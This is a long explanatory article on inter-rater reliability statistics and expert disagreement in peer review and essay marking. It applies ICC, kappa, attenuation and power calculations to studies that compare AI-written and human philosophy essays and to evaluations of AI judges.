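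Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, demonstrated the effect with scores for grant proposals. An earlier study had found a reliability of zero for 25 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, all of which had won funding and so were probably good. Other researchers cited that result as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues analysed 2,076 proposals of all levels of quality and estimated the reliability of a single grader at 0.34. When they kept only the top two-thirds, the estimate was exactly zero.

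The drop in reliability is exaggerated because the top proposals were chosen using the same scores that were then tested for agreement. This guarantees that the remaining proposals have similar average scores but does little to reduce the disagreement about each one. Reliability would probably have fallen less if the proposals had been chosen by an independent measure. It would still have fallen, because a narrower range of quality reduces the variance between proposals, which is the numerator of the reliability fraction.

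This matters for AI studies because models and educated people may both write competent essays. The Durham study's scripts may have been especially similar in quality, since each contained five essays and a strong answer could offset a weak one. Its near-zero ICC therefore doesn't show that the graders were incompetent. Researchers could also raise an ICC by adding some very weak essays that every grader would mark down, without improving the grading.

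Erosheva and colleagues mention the simple alternative of reporting the size of the graders' errors directly. In the example, an unwanted variance of 64 means that a single mark is typically off by about 8 points. This error is the same for the mixed essays and the graduate seminar, even though their ICCs are 0.36 and 0.12. A reader can compare the 8 points with the gap a study claims to have found.

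### Why the statistics don't convert into one another

The two graders who differed by exactly ten points show how far apart the statistics can be. Their six marks (50, 60 and 70 from one, and 40, 50 and 60 from the other) give all of these results:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Consistency ICC, single grader | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, single grader | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.55 |
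| Cohen's kappa, with a pass mark of 55 | 0.40 |
| Essays with identical marks | 0% |
| Average distance between marks | 10 points |

These figures are all correct, and they differ because each statistic defines agreement differently. The consistency ICC leaves out the constant ten-point gap between the graders, while alpha counts it as disagreement. Kappa depends only on which side of the pass mark each score falls, so marks of 54 and 56 count as a disagreement and marks of 56 and 95 count as an agreement.

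Agreement statistics also differ widely when applied to larger sets of scores. In *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) applied a range of them to an artificial set of scores in which four graders rated the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies. The results ran from 0.04 to 0.92, and the ICC was 0.16. They suggest that the statistics rest on different ideas of what agreement is, and warn elsewhere that researchers could pick the most flattering one.

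Comparing an ICC from one study with a kappa from another is therefore risky. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a review of 48 studies of journal refereeing in which ICCs and similar statistics averaged 0.34 and kappas averaged 0.17. These averages do not show that referees agreed half as well in the studies that used kappa. One partial exception is a version of kappa for ordered grades that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, which Hallgren notes is interchangeable with one form of the ICC.

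Cooper and colleagues report average distances between graders' scores, which are even harder to compare with the other measures. Half of their main measure is the difference between two graders' overall scores for a critique. The other half is a weighted average of the differences on separate criteria, such as clarity and correctness. If the critique is very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count. A distance of 0 means identical scores, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

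They also multiply two of the criteria, centrality (how central the point under attack is) and strength (how well the attack succeeds), because it is often unclear which of the two a weakness belongs to. For one critique about approval voting, one grader gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the graders nearly agreed, and the total distance between them was only 0.013.

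The distance between scores can be small even when graders can't tell good texts from bad ones. The average overall score in LMCA is a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues found that an AI judge that gave every critique that average, without reading any, would have a lower mean squared error (the average of the squared distances) than all but a few leading models. Its ICC with a human grader would be zero, because scores that never vary can't track differences in quality. To compare a study that reports distances with one that reports an ICC, a researcher would need the original scores.

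## How far do experts agree on the quality of philosophical work?

Nobody seems to have published inter-rater reliability figures for philosophy journal referees, or for university teachers marking the same philosophy essays. Estimates therefore rely on a few indirect clues and on figures from other fields, where two experts reading the same paper often agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

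### Clues from philosophy

*Ergo* is one of the few philosophy journals whose records an editor has analysed in public. Jonathan Weisberg, one of its managing editors, compared the verdicts of its male and female referees, as Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017) recounts. Women recommended rejection or major revisions more often than men, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven (p = 0.09). The comparison measures severity, so it doesn't show whether two referees would agree about the same paper. Weisberg also looked at papers with conflicting recommendations, but he was checking whether the harsher one tends to win, not how often referees disagree.

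A simple count of matching verdicts at *Ergo* would be hard to interpret because the journal's *Peer Review Policy* lets an editor reject a paper after one negative report. The set of papers with two reports therefore excludes many that both referees would have rejected, which are probably the easiest to agree on.

*Ergo* abolished "major revisions" in 2024, leaving only acceptance, minor revisions and rejection, according to Daily Nous' *Ergo Eliminates “Major Revisions” Option for Editors and Referees* (2024). Before the change, if two referees both thought a paper was promising but needed a thorough rewrite, one might have chosen major revisions and the other rejection. Now both should reject it, so the records will show more agreement even though the referees' opinions are the same.

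A referee's verdict can also be a poor summary of what they think. *How to Read Rejection*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes papers for which two referees tick "minor revision" but make clear in their comments that they merely found no major flaws. The editors may well reject such a paper despite its two favourable verdicts.

Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, noted that the vast literature on peer review had left philosophy out. They surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals, and 17 replied. About 63% said they sometimes decided from a single report, in which case there is no agreement between referees to measure. About 38% gave some consideration to choosing referees with different viewpoints, which presumably lowers agreement.

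Lee and Schunn also analysed 423 reviews of papers submitted to a cognitive science conference, but they studied the reviews' tone rather than agreement between reviewers. Inflammatory comments appeared in 13% of the philosophy reviews and 7% of the psychology reviews. The reported inter-rater reliability of over 90% measures agreement between the two people who classified the comments, not between philosophy referees.

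The closest figure for expert agreement on essays is the Durham study's ICC of about zero. It is a poor guide to philosophy in general because the scripts may have been very similar. Cooper and colleagues measured agreement on philosophical critiques, but judging a critique of one position is a much narrower task than judging a whole essay.

### Journals and conferences in other fields

The best general figures come from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Most of the results came from scales with no more than nine grades. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.34 when measured by ICCs and correlations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40) and 0.17 when measured by kappa (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21).

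Even these averages may be too high. Small studies reported better agreement than large ones, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies get published mainly when they find good agreement. When they gave large studies more weight in the average, the ICC was 0.23.

These figures may not apply to philosophy, because the analysis by Bornmann and colleagues had no category for the humanities. It found no effect of discipline, but it was too imprecise to rule out large differences between the disciplines it did cover. If the reliability in the social sciences is 0.33, the reliability in the natural sciences could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.45, given the margin of error. To explain the absence of an effect, Bornmann and colleagues mention the sociologist Stephen Cole's view that experts in every field lack consensus about new work at the research frontier. If Cole is right, there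 is no special reason to expect philosophers to agree much more or less than other experts.

Other fields give similar results. Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer report that the correlation between referees' recommendations at a major finance conference was only 0.28. They also describe data from eight economics and finance journals, where knowing that one referee wanted to invite a revision barely changed the odds that another would.

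Most of these studies had only two or three referees per paper, which makes it hard to tell what the disagreement consists of. Rothwell and Martyn studied two neuroscience conferences where 14 or 16 reviewers rated every abstract from 1 to 6. *Reproducible peer review* reports that differences between these abstracts accounted for only 11% to 15% of the variation in scores, and differences in the reviewers' severity for 27% to 32%. More than half of the variation came from reviewers' reactions to particular abstracts, or from chance. Abstracts contain little information, so experts might agree more about full papers, although Bornmann and colleagues found no clear difference in agreement between the two.

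Individual referees can disagree and still contribute to a sensible joint decision, so some conferences have compared whole committees. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. In 2021, the committees made opposite decisions on 23% of the papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They estimate that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated the review process.

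Those two figures are consistent because most submissions are rejected. If the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, each accepted about 11.5% that the other rejected. If those papers were half of each committee's acceptances, each accepted about 23% of all papers. Two committees that accepted 23% at random would disagree on about 35% of papers, so the implied kappa is 1 − (0.23 ÷ 0.35), or roughly 0.35. This is about twice the average Bornmann and colleagues found for individual referees. Pooling several reviews probably explains some of the difference, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different fields.

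Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reanalysed the 2014 experiment and concluded that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective, so a single reviewer's reliability can't have been higher than 0.5. They also found that scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Perhaps experts can tell weak papers from decent ones but can't rank the good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, though, and depend on things a reviewer can't foresee.

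An experiment at the European Symposium on Algorithms suggests that even the best-liked papers can be accepted by one committee and rejected by another. Members scored papers from −2 to +2, and a paper with only +2 scores was a clear accept that seemed too good to need discussion. Communications of the ACM's *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* reports that nine papers were clear accepts in one committee. The other committee rejected four of them and rated only two as clear accepts. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage.

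### Examinations

School examiners appear to agree more than journal referees do. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four experienced teachers marked essay answers from 290 biology scripts. Their marks correlated at 0.64 on average. When the researcher averaged the teachers' marks in pairs, the correlation rose to 0.84, though some pairs may have shared a teacher, which would automatically raise the correlation.

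This doesn't mean that a biology teacher is twice as reliable as a journal referee. A correlation isn't lowered when one marker is consistently harsher than another, and the 290 school pupils probably varied more in ability than authors who submit to a journal. The teachers were also marking answers on an agreed syllabus, whereas a referee has to decide whether a paper adds something new.

University essays are closer to the philosophy essays in AI studies. In 1994, Newstead and Dennis asked 14 experienced psychology examiners to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first-class mark, and another gave it 50, on the border between second and third class. This was the most extreme case, and with 14 examiners the gap between the highest and lowest marks will often be large even if most of the marks are close together. Still, a student whose essay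 went to only one of those two examiners could not have known how much the mark depended on who gave it.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has measured agreement on a much larger scale. Its *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that senior examiners choose some answers in advance and give each a "definitive" mark. Exam boards then mix these answers into the examiners' ordinary work, typically as about 5% of what they mark, and the examiners score them without knowing which they are. On individual questions, examiners matched the definitive mark 95% of the time in physics but only 50% in English, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*.

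English is probably the better guide to philosophy, since both subjects ask for extended argument about questions with more than one defensible answer. But some of the gap arises from the number of marks available. If a physics question is worth two marks and an English question is worth thirty, there are many more ways to miss the exact mark in English, and being one mark out is trivial. The definitive mark is also only a senior examiner's judgement, and an examiner who departs from it might occasionally have read the essay better.

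Ofqual's later report, *Marking consistency metrics an update*, found that consistency was roughly stable between 2013 and 2017, so the examiners' performance doesn't seem to be a temporary problem.

### Short arguments and debates

Computational linguists have collected large sets of judgements about arguments, but these don't always show how well people agree. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Paid online workers made 13,952 pairwise comparisons, choosing the argument with better logical quality (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the argument would persuade its audience) or dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement).

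Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody can calculate how often two workers would have agreed. That makes it hard to say how good the best of the 12 language models tested by Ocampo and colleagues was. It agreed with the workers with a kappa of 0.49, which is about as good as another person if two workers would have reached 0.5, but far worse if they would have reached 0.8. Even if we knew how far the workers agreed, we would learn little about philosophers, because these were online workers rather than experts in argument.

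*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 six-turn debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate, choosing a winner and scoring 11 aspects of quality from 0 to 100. The model won 51.2% of the time.

A win rate near one half is compatible with any level of agreement between the graders. All five might have agreed on the winner of every debate, with the model winning about half, or they might have split three to two each time. Full agreement would mean that the model was excellent in some debates and poor in others, while constant splits would mean that the two sides were close in nearly all of them. The scores for separate aspects are more useful for understanding why graders might split. The model generally did better than humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence,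 and about as well on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality. A grader who cares a lot about presentation would therefore tend to prefer the model, and one who ignores it would often find the two about equal.

### Why experts differ

Bornmann and colleagues found very few studies that tried to identify why reviewers disagree, for example by comparing their comments. Nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement about a philosophy essay comes from each possible cause. The causes matter because more careful grading would remove only some of them.

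Experts may give an essay the same score on every criterion and still disagree about its overall quality, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two graders both give one essay 80 for rigour and 50 for originality, and another 60 and 75. If the first grader weights rigour at 70% and originality at 30%, the first essay scores higher, 71 to 64.5. If the second grader reverses the weights, the second essay scores higher, 70.5 to 59. Neither grader has made a mistake, and rereading the essays wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

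Philosophers seem to disagree about these weights. In *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (Daily Nous, 2023), Richard Yetter Chappell complains that referees give too much weight to objections, often idiosyncratic ones, and too little to a paper's originality and significance. Chappell also wants referees to say whether most other experts would share their verdict. It would be useful to ask graders this too, because a score alone doesn't show when a grader knows their opinion is unusual.

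Scoring each virtue separately wouldn't remove all the disagreement. In *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, Thelwall and Hołyst studied physics referees who did this and found only moderate agreement. Their explanations include a lack of shared norms and differences in what referees know and assume. An idea will look original to a philosopher who has never met it, but not to one who refereed papers on it last year. Checking the literature might help the first philosopher, but reading the essay more carefully won't help much.

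Graders may also read the same words differently. An essay might say that we are responsible for an action only if we "could have done otherwise". One grader may take this to mean that we would have acted differently if we had wanted to, and another that we could have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature. The argument might be convincing on the first reading and hopeless on the second. If the essay defines the phrase, careful graders should be able to agree on what it means. If it doesn't, they can still differ over which reading is fairer or how many marks to deduct for the ambiguity.

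Some deeper disagreements arise because philosophers belong to different schools. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, argue that peer review in philosophy has been partisan about approaches, drawing partly on the history of the journal *Mind*. They accept that mainstream philosophers widely agree about how to do philosophy. But in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, they deny that any approach has been shown to answer substantive philosophical questions reliably, so they see no good reason to prefer mainstream standards.

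A panel drawn entirely from one school might agree closely about what counts as a clear and rigorous essay. Adding an excellent philosopher from another tradition could lower the ICC without making anyone's grading worse. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* notes that evaluators can also agree because they share a prejudice or have misread a paper in the same way. Graders from the same school can still disagree because they favor different philosophical conclusions.

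Differences in graders' severity explained about twice as much of the variation in Rothwell and Martyn's data as the quality of the abstracts did. In a comment on Weisberg's analysis, Tom Hurka recalled from editing a journal that younger referees seemed tougher than older ones. Weisberg called this folk wisdom that he would like to test. A severe grader isn't necessarily careless, and might be the most consistent on the panel. Telling graders to concentrate harder won't correct for severity, but researchers can do so if each grader marks enough of the same texts.

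The remaining source of disagreement is carelessness. A grader might skim the crucial paragraph, forget the rubric halfway through a long pile, or type 56 instead of 65. More care would remove nearly all of these errors. Having philosophers mark the same essays twice would show how common they are. If graders contradicted themselves nearly as much as they contradicted one another, better working conditions might help a lot. If each grader was consistent, the disagreement would have to come from differences in how severely they grade, how they weight the criteria, how they read the essay, or which philosophical school they belong to.

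Some scholars think that low agreement isn't a fault. Bornmann and colleagues quote one who regards too much agreement as a sign that a journal has chosen its reviewers badly, because some of them are redundant. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat…?*, argues that journals can survive low agreement and that critics have exaggerated the problem. Carole Lee has made a related case, which *Peer review agreement* discusses. If reviewers can legitimately differ, turning their opinions into numbers early and averaging them discards useful information, and it would be better to let them talk to each other.

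This is a good defence of journals, whose editors want advice. If one referee says that a paper's central argument fails and another says that its main distinction is new and important, the editor can ask the author to fix the argument. The defence is less helpful to researchers comparing AI and human essays. If they keep only the overall marks, a 40 and an 80 from those two referees average to 60, the same as if both had thought the paper mediocre.

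## How does disagreement limit what grading can detect?

Researchers comparing AI and human essays have good reason to average marks from several graders, because a single mark is so unreliable, although averaging a 40 and an 80 hides what the two graders disagreed about. If researchers know how unreliable a single mark is, they can calculate how much averaging would help and the smallest difference between AI and human essays that a panel has a fair chance of detecting.

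### How noise weakens a correlation

In the earlier example, essay quality had a variance of 36, and severity, graders' reactions and chance added another 64, for a total of 100. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance, so the standard deviation was 6 marks for quality and 10 for the marks graders gave.

Suppose two graders mark the same essays and a researcher correlates their marks. The correlation is the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of marks rise and fall together, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If each grader's errors are unrelated to the other's and to the essays' quality, they don't change the covariance on average, because they move the two marks in opposite directions as often as in the same direction. The covariance therefore stays at 36, its value if both graders judged quality perfectly. But the errors raise both standard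 deviations from 6 to 10, so the correlation falls from 36 ÷ (6 × 6), or 1, to 36 ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.36.

Each grader's errors have multiplied the correlation by 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6, which is the square root of that grader's reliability. The general formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set of scores × reliability of the other)

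This shrinking is called attenuation. If rigour and originality truly correlate at 0.8, and separate graders score each of them with a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation will be about 0.29. The old textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that a larger sample doesn't correct this. Marking more essays only gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken figure.

A perfect judge would score every essay at exactly its quality. These scores would contain no error, so their reliability and their true correlation with quality would both be 1, and the formula would reduce to the square root of the experts' reliability. With a reliability of 0.36, even a perfect judge should expect a correlation of only 0.6 with one expert's marks. In a small sample, a perfect judge might land above or below this ceiling by luck.

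In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) proves a version of this result for collections in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels that score the same items, so Cumlin tested the method by splitting existing panels in half. For one set of speech recordings, the method predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the halves, and the actual correlation was 0.801. The least accurate prediction, for another set of recordings, was 0.258, compared with an actual correlation of 0.297. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, which would be difficult in many studies of AI-written philosophy.

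A real AI judge is noisy too, because it may score the same essay differently on another occasion. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) shows one way to account for this. The researchers trained ten versions of each image-rating model, correlated their predictions to estimate the model's reliability, and used that figure in the formula alongside the human reliability. If an AI judge had a reliability of 0.9 and the expert had 0.36, the highest correlation to expect would be about 0.57, instead of 0.6 for a perfectly reliable judge.

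### What extra graders add

Averaging the marks of several graders leaves the quality variance as it is and divides the unwanted variance by the number of graders. If a single grader's reliability is *r*, quality makes up a share *r* of the variance and everything else makes up 1 − *r*. With *k* graders, the reliability of the average is therefore *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

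reliability of *k* graders = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

No one has a good value of *r* for philosophy essays, but 0.34, the average Bornmann and colleagues found for journal referees, is a reasonable stand-in. With three graders, reliability is then 1.02 ÷ 1.68, or about 0.61, and with five it is 1.70 ÷ 2.36, or about 0.72. To reach 0.90, researchers would need 18 graders for every essay, and even then a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only 0.95 with the panel's.

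The first few extra graders help most. Going from one grader to five raises the ceiling from 0.58 to 0.85, and going from five to 18 raises it by only another 0.10. The results also depend heavily on the reliability assumed for a single grader. At 0.23, Bornmann and colleagues' more cautious estimate, five graders reach a reliability of only 0.60, and it takes 31 to reach 0.90.

In some tasks, a single rating is very unreliable. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and one rating had a reliability of 0.138. The ceiling, meaning the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with the ratings, was 0.37 with one rating per picture, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The paper's model had a correlation of 0.262 with the ratings collected, about 35% of the estimated ceiling for those ratings.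 Comparing the model with the ceiling showed that noise in the ratings explained part of the low correlation, but the model's own errors explained most of it.

Reliability is the correlation expected between the average scores of two panels of the same size. The ceiling is the correlation expected between a panel's average scores and those of a perfect judge, and it is higher because a perfect judge makes no errors. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent the meanings of words, averages of eight ratings had reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.84, which correspond to ceilings between 0.85 and 0.92.

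### Comparing AI essays with human ones

Random grading errors don't shrink the average gap in marks, but they spread the individual marks more widely, which makes the gap harder to distinguish from chance. If AI essays are 3 marks better than human ones, a large enough study will find a gap of about 3 marks, however erratic the graders are. If differences in quality alone give the marks a standard deviation of 6, that gap is 0.5 standard deviations, but it falls to 0.3 if grading errors raise the standard deviation to 10.

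The apparent difference, in standard deviations, is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Here is what happens to a true difference of half a standard deviation if a single grader's reliability is 0.34:

| Graders per essay | Reliability | Ceiling | Apparent difference | Essays needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 185 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 103 |
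| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 87 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 70 |
| Perfect grading | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 |

The last column gives the approximate number of AI essays, and the same number of human essays, needed for 80% power. With 80% power, a study has an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level if the difference is real. A shortcut is to divide the number of essays needed with perfect grading by the reliability. For one grader per essay, that is 63 ÷ 0.34, or about 185. *Power Contours*, a paper on planning experiments in psychology and neuroscience, uses the same link between repeated measurement, larger apparent effects and greater power.

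Using five graders per essay cuts the number of essays needed by more than half, but it takes about 870 readings instead of 370. It therefore suits researchers who are short of essays more than those short of graders' time.

Half a standard deviation is a fairly large difference. If the true difference were 0.2 standard deviations, a study with one grader per essay would need more than 1,100 essays in each group. If each essay took half an hour to grade, philosophers would have to spend more than 1,100 hours grading them all.

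Most studies are much smaller. With 30 essays in each group and one grader per essay, a researcher would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the groups are equal. A significant result would exaggerate the difference, because the grades would have to differ by more than about 0.5 standard deviations to reach significance, while disagreement among graders reduces the expected difference to 0.29.

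This way of measuring differences stops working when the essays hardly vary in quality, as may have been true in the Durham study, because half of that variation is too small to be a useful target. It is then better to decide how many marks would matter and plan the study to detect a difference of that size.

### Picking the better of two

If graders choose the better of two texts instead of giving marks, researchers can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose each grader has the same chance *p* of picking the better text, and one grader's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. Two graders agree if both are right, which has a probability of *p*², or if both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². If they agree on 60% of pairs, then:

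*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.60

The solution is about 0.72, so each grader picks the better text about 72% of the time. This accuracy is higher than the 60% agreement rate because two graders who are usually right still disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. A majority vote picks the better text about 81% of the time with three such graders and about 87% of the time with five.

An AI system that wrote the better essay in every pair would therefore win only 72% of the comparisons judged by single graders. Win rates in blind comparisons need adjusting for this. If the AI won 65% of the comparisons, it would have written the better essay in about 84% of the pairs, provided the graders were equally accurate whichever side had the better essay.

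The 72% is a best case, because some pairs are easier to judge than others. Suppose one essay is obviously better in 20% of the pairs, and graders can only guess in the other 80%. They will agree on all the obvious pairs and on half of the rest, so their overall agreement is again 60%. But each grader now picks the better essay only 60% of the time, and adding more graders doesn't help, because the majority verdict on the other pairs is still random. Researchers could detect this by giving each pair to several graders, whose verdicts would be unanimous on the obvious pairs and randomly divided on the others.

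The equation has a second solution, at about 0.28. Two graders who each pick the *worse* text 72% of the time also agree on 60% of pairs. Nobody expects philosophers to be that bad in general, but agreement alone can't rule it out for a particular kind of pair, for example when one essay is fluent and empty and the other is clumsy and right.

### Disagreement that doesn't average out

All these calculations treat disagreement as noise, with each grader's errors independent of other graders' errors and of whether a person or an AI wrote the essay. Some errors are like this. A grader might accidentally skim a paragraph in either kind of essay, and over many essays the effects cancel out.

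Cooper and colleagues' test set gives an idea of how much noise a single philosophical grader can remove by rechecking her scores. Their main grader's first scores were on average 0.123 away from the panel's final average, on the distance measure described earlier. After she rechecked most of them, but before any discussion, the distance was 0.077. Part of the improvement may have come from changes to the rubric, since she had first scored many critiques under earlier versions. She could also see scores from the best AI judges while rechecking, although Cooper and colleagues thought this helped little compared with the second look. Even so, a good part of the original distance seems to have been ordinary error.

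The panel's discussions then brought most of the remaining large disagreements down to 0.3 or less. The final scores may still be less reliable than their closeness suggests, because graders who have talked for hours may have adopted a persuasive colleague's mistake as well as corrected one another's. The Spearman-Brown formula works only if graders err independently, so researchers should apply it to the scores from before a discussion.

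Graders also differ in taste. One philosopher may enjoy the careful signposting that AI systems tend to produce and mark AI essays a little higher than most philosophers would. Another may find it tedious and mark them lower. If each grader reads a thousand essays, the slips will cancel out but the effects of taste won't, because the signposting recurs across the essays. A researcher who wants to know what philosophers in general would think has to average over many philosophers as well as many essays.

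Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the statistics for psychology experiments in which people respond to a sample of words, faces or other targets. In a grading study, the graders are the people and the essays are the targets. Judd and colleagues show that if one of the two samples stays fixed, increasing the other usually raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. Many researchers wrongly assume that a large enough sample of either will give them adequate power. Suppose an experiment uses eight targets, four in each condition, and differences between targets account for 30% of the variation in responses. By their formula, the chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation never rises much above one in five, even with unlimited participants.

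Studies of AI-written philosophy are likely to have plenty of essays but too few graders, since generating another hundred essays is much easier than recruiting another five philosophers. Psychologists tend to have the opposite problem, with plenty of participants but too few items for them to judge.

Suppose graders' preferences for AI or human essays vary around the profession's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, measured in standard deviations of essay quality. If the average philosopher would rate the AI essays 0.2 higher, many graders will rate them anywhere from 0.1 lower to 0.5 higher. The average preference of five randomly chosen graders has a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √5, or 0.13. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.38, so five graders can't reliably detect a smaller difference, however many essays they read.

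Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes the researcher already knows how much preferences vary. Judd and colleagues use a calculation that accounts for having to estimate that variation from the sample. It gives a limit nearer 0.5 with five graders and about 0.3 with ten.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how much philosophers vary in this way. The Durham graders' preferences barely differed, but they had all worked on the same module and were marking very short essays. A panel from several philosophical traditions, reading full-length papers, could easily vary more. The limit doesn't apply if the researcher only wants to know what these five graders think, but few readers would care much about that.

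Ignoring differences in taste also produces false discoveries. For example, five graders with preferences like these might each mark 200 AI essays and 200 human ones, when philosophers in general would see no difference between the two groups. A researcher who allows for variation between essays but treats the five graders as the whole profession will find a "significant" difference about one time in five, instead of the intended one in twenty. Adding essays makes this error more likely, because the researcher estimates the five graders' tastes more precisely but still mistakes them for the profession's.

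A bias that all the graders share doesn't average out. Suppose every philosopher adds 3 marks for polished prose that doesn't improve the argument, and only the AI essays are polished. A panel of any size, reading any number of essays, would overrate the AI essays by 3 marks, which is half a standard deviation of quality in the running example. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The ICC wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a shared taste for polish tends to raise it.

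The remedies therefore depend on the type of disagreement:

| Type of disagreement | Do more essays reduce it? | Do more graders reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and reactions to particular essays | Yes | Yes |
| A grader's own taste for AI or human writing | No | Yes |
| A bias shared by all graders | No | No |

Severity isn't in the table because it cancels out if every grader marks the same mix of AI and human essays.

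Cumlin's test can't detect a shared bias either. If everyone on a panel overrates polish, both halves will too, and their scores will match as well as the formula predicts.

### Is agreement between graders a ceiling?

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that an AI system can agree with human graders more than the graders agree with one another. If two philosophers' marks correlate at 0.34, an AI judge that reached 0.34 might still be able to do better. An earlier review had already found 20 systems, described in six papers, that beat the agreement between people. People who build AI systems often say that agreement between graders is the upper limit, and Richie and colleagues found this claim in well-cited papers, university lectures and textbook slides.

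Richie and colleagues simulated two graders who sorted items into two classes with a good deal of randomness. They trained a simple model on labels from both graders and tested it on new items. Kappa was only 0.16 between the graders, but about 0.35 between the model and the graders. The model agreed with them more because it had learned the pattern behind the labels and applied it consistently, while each grader's labels still varied randomly.

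The model's advantage grew when the graders had different standards, even though it was learning from contradictory labels. It learned a standard between those of the two graders, which put it closer to each of them than they were to each other. Richie and colleagues tried 54 combinations of conditions, and the model lost in only eight, all of which hid from it a factor that the graders were using. This exception is important for philosophy because an AI judge that can't recognize what makes an objection clever will do worse than a human grader, however noisy the humans are.

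The same result follows from the attenuation formula. If a single grader has a reliability of 0.34, these are the correlations to expect:

| | With one grader's marks | With the average of five graders |
|---|---|---|
| Another grader | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The average of another five graders | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| A perfect judge | 0.58 | 0.85 |

An AI judge that correlates at 0.5 with individual philosophers agrees with them more than they agree with one another, but still falls short of 0.58. It can also match the panel's average better than a typical philosopher would, since a philosopher new to the panel should expect a correlation of only 0.49 with that average.

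Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives two benchmarks for essay-scoring software. The theoretical ceiling is the agreement expected from a scorer that knows the true scores perfectly. What Uto calls the human-like ceiling is the agreement expected from a scorer whose errors are as large as one human grader's. In a simulation with 1,000 essays, two graders and the highest level of noise, the graders agreed with each other at 0.48 on a version of kappa for ordered grades. The human-like ceiling was 0.56, and a scorer that knew the true scores reached 0.80, very close to the 0.81 that the formula predicted. Software that matched the graders' 0.48 would therefore still have had a lot of room to improve.

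The human-like figure is useful for deciding whether software could replace one grader, but calling it a ceiling is confusing because a good system can exceed it. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained graders scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. A single grader should correlate with the consensus at about 0.60, and a perfect scorer at 0.99. The automated scorer exceeded 0.60. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses clearer labels for the same two benchmarks, distinguishing a typical human rater from an ideal model.

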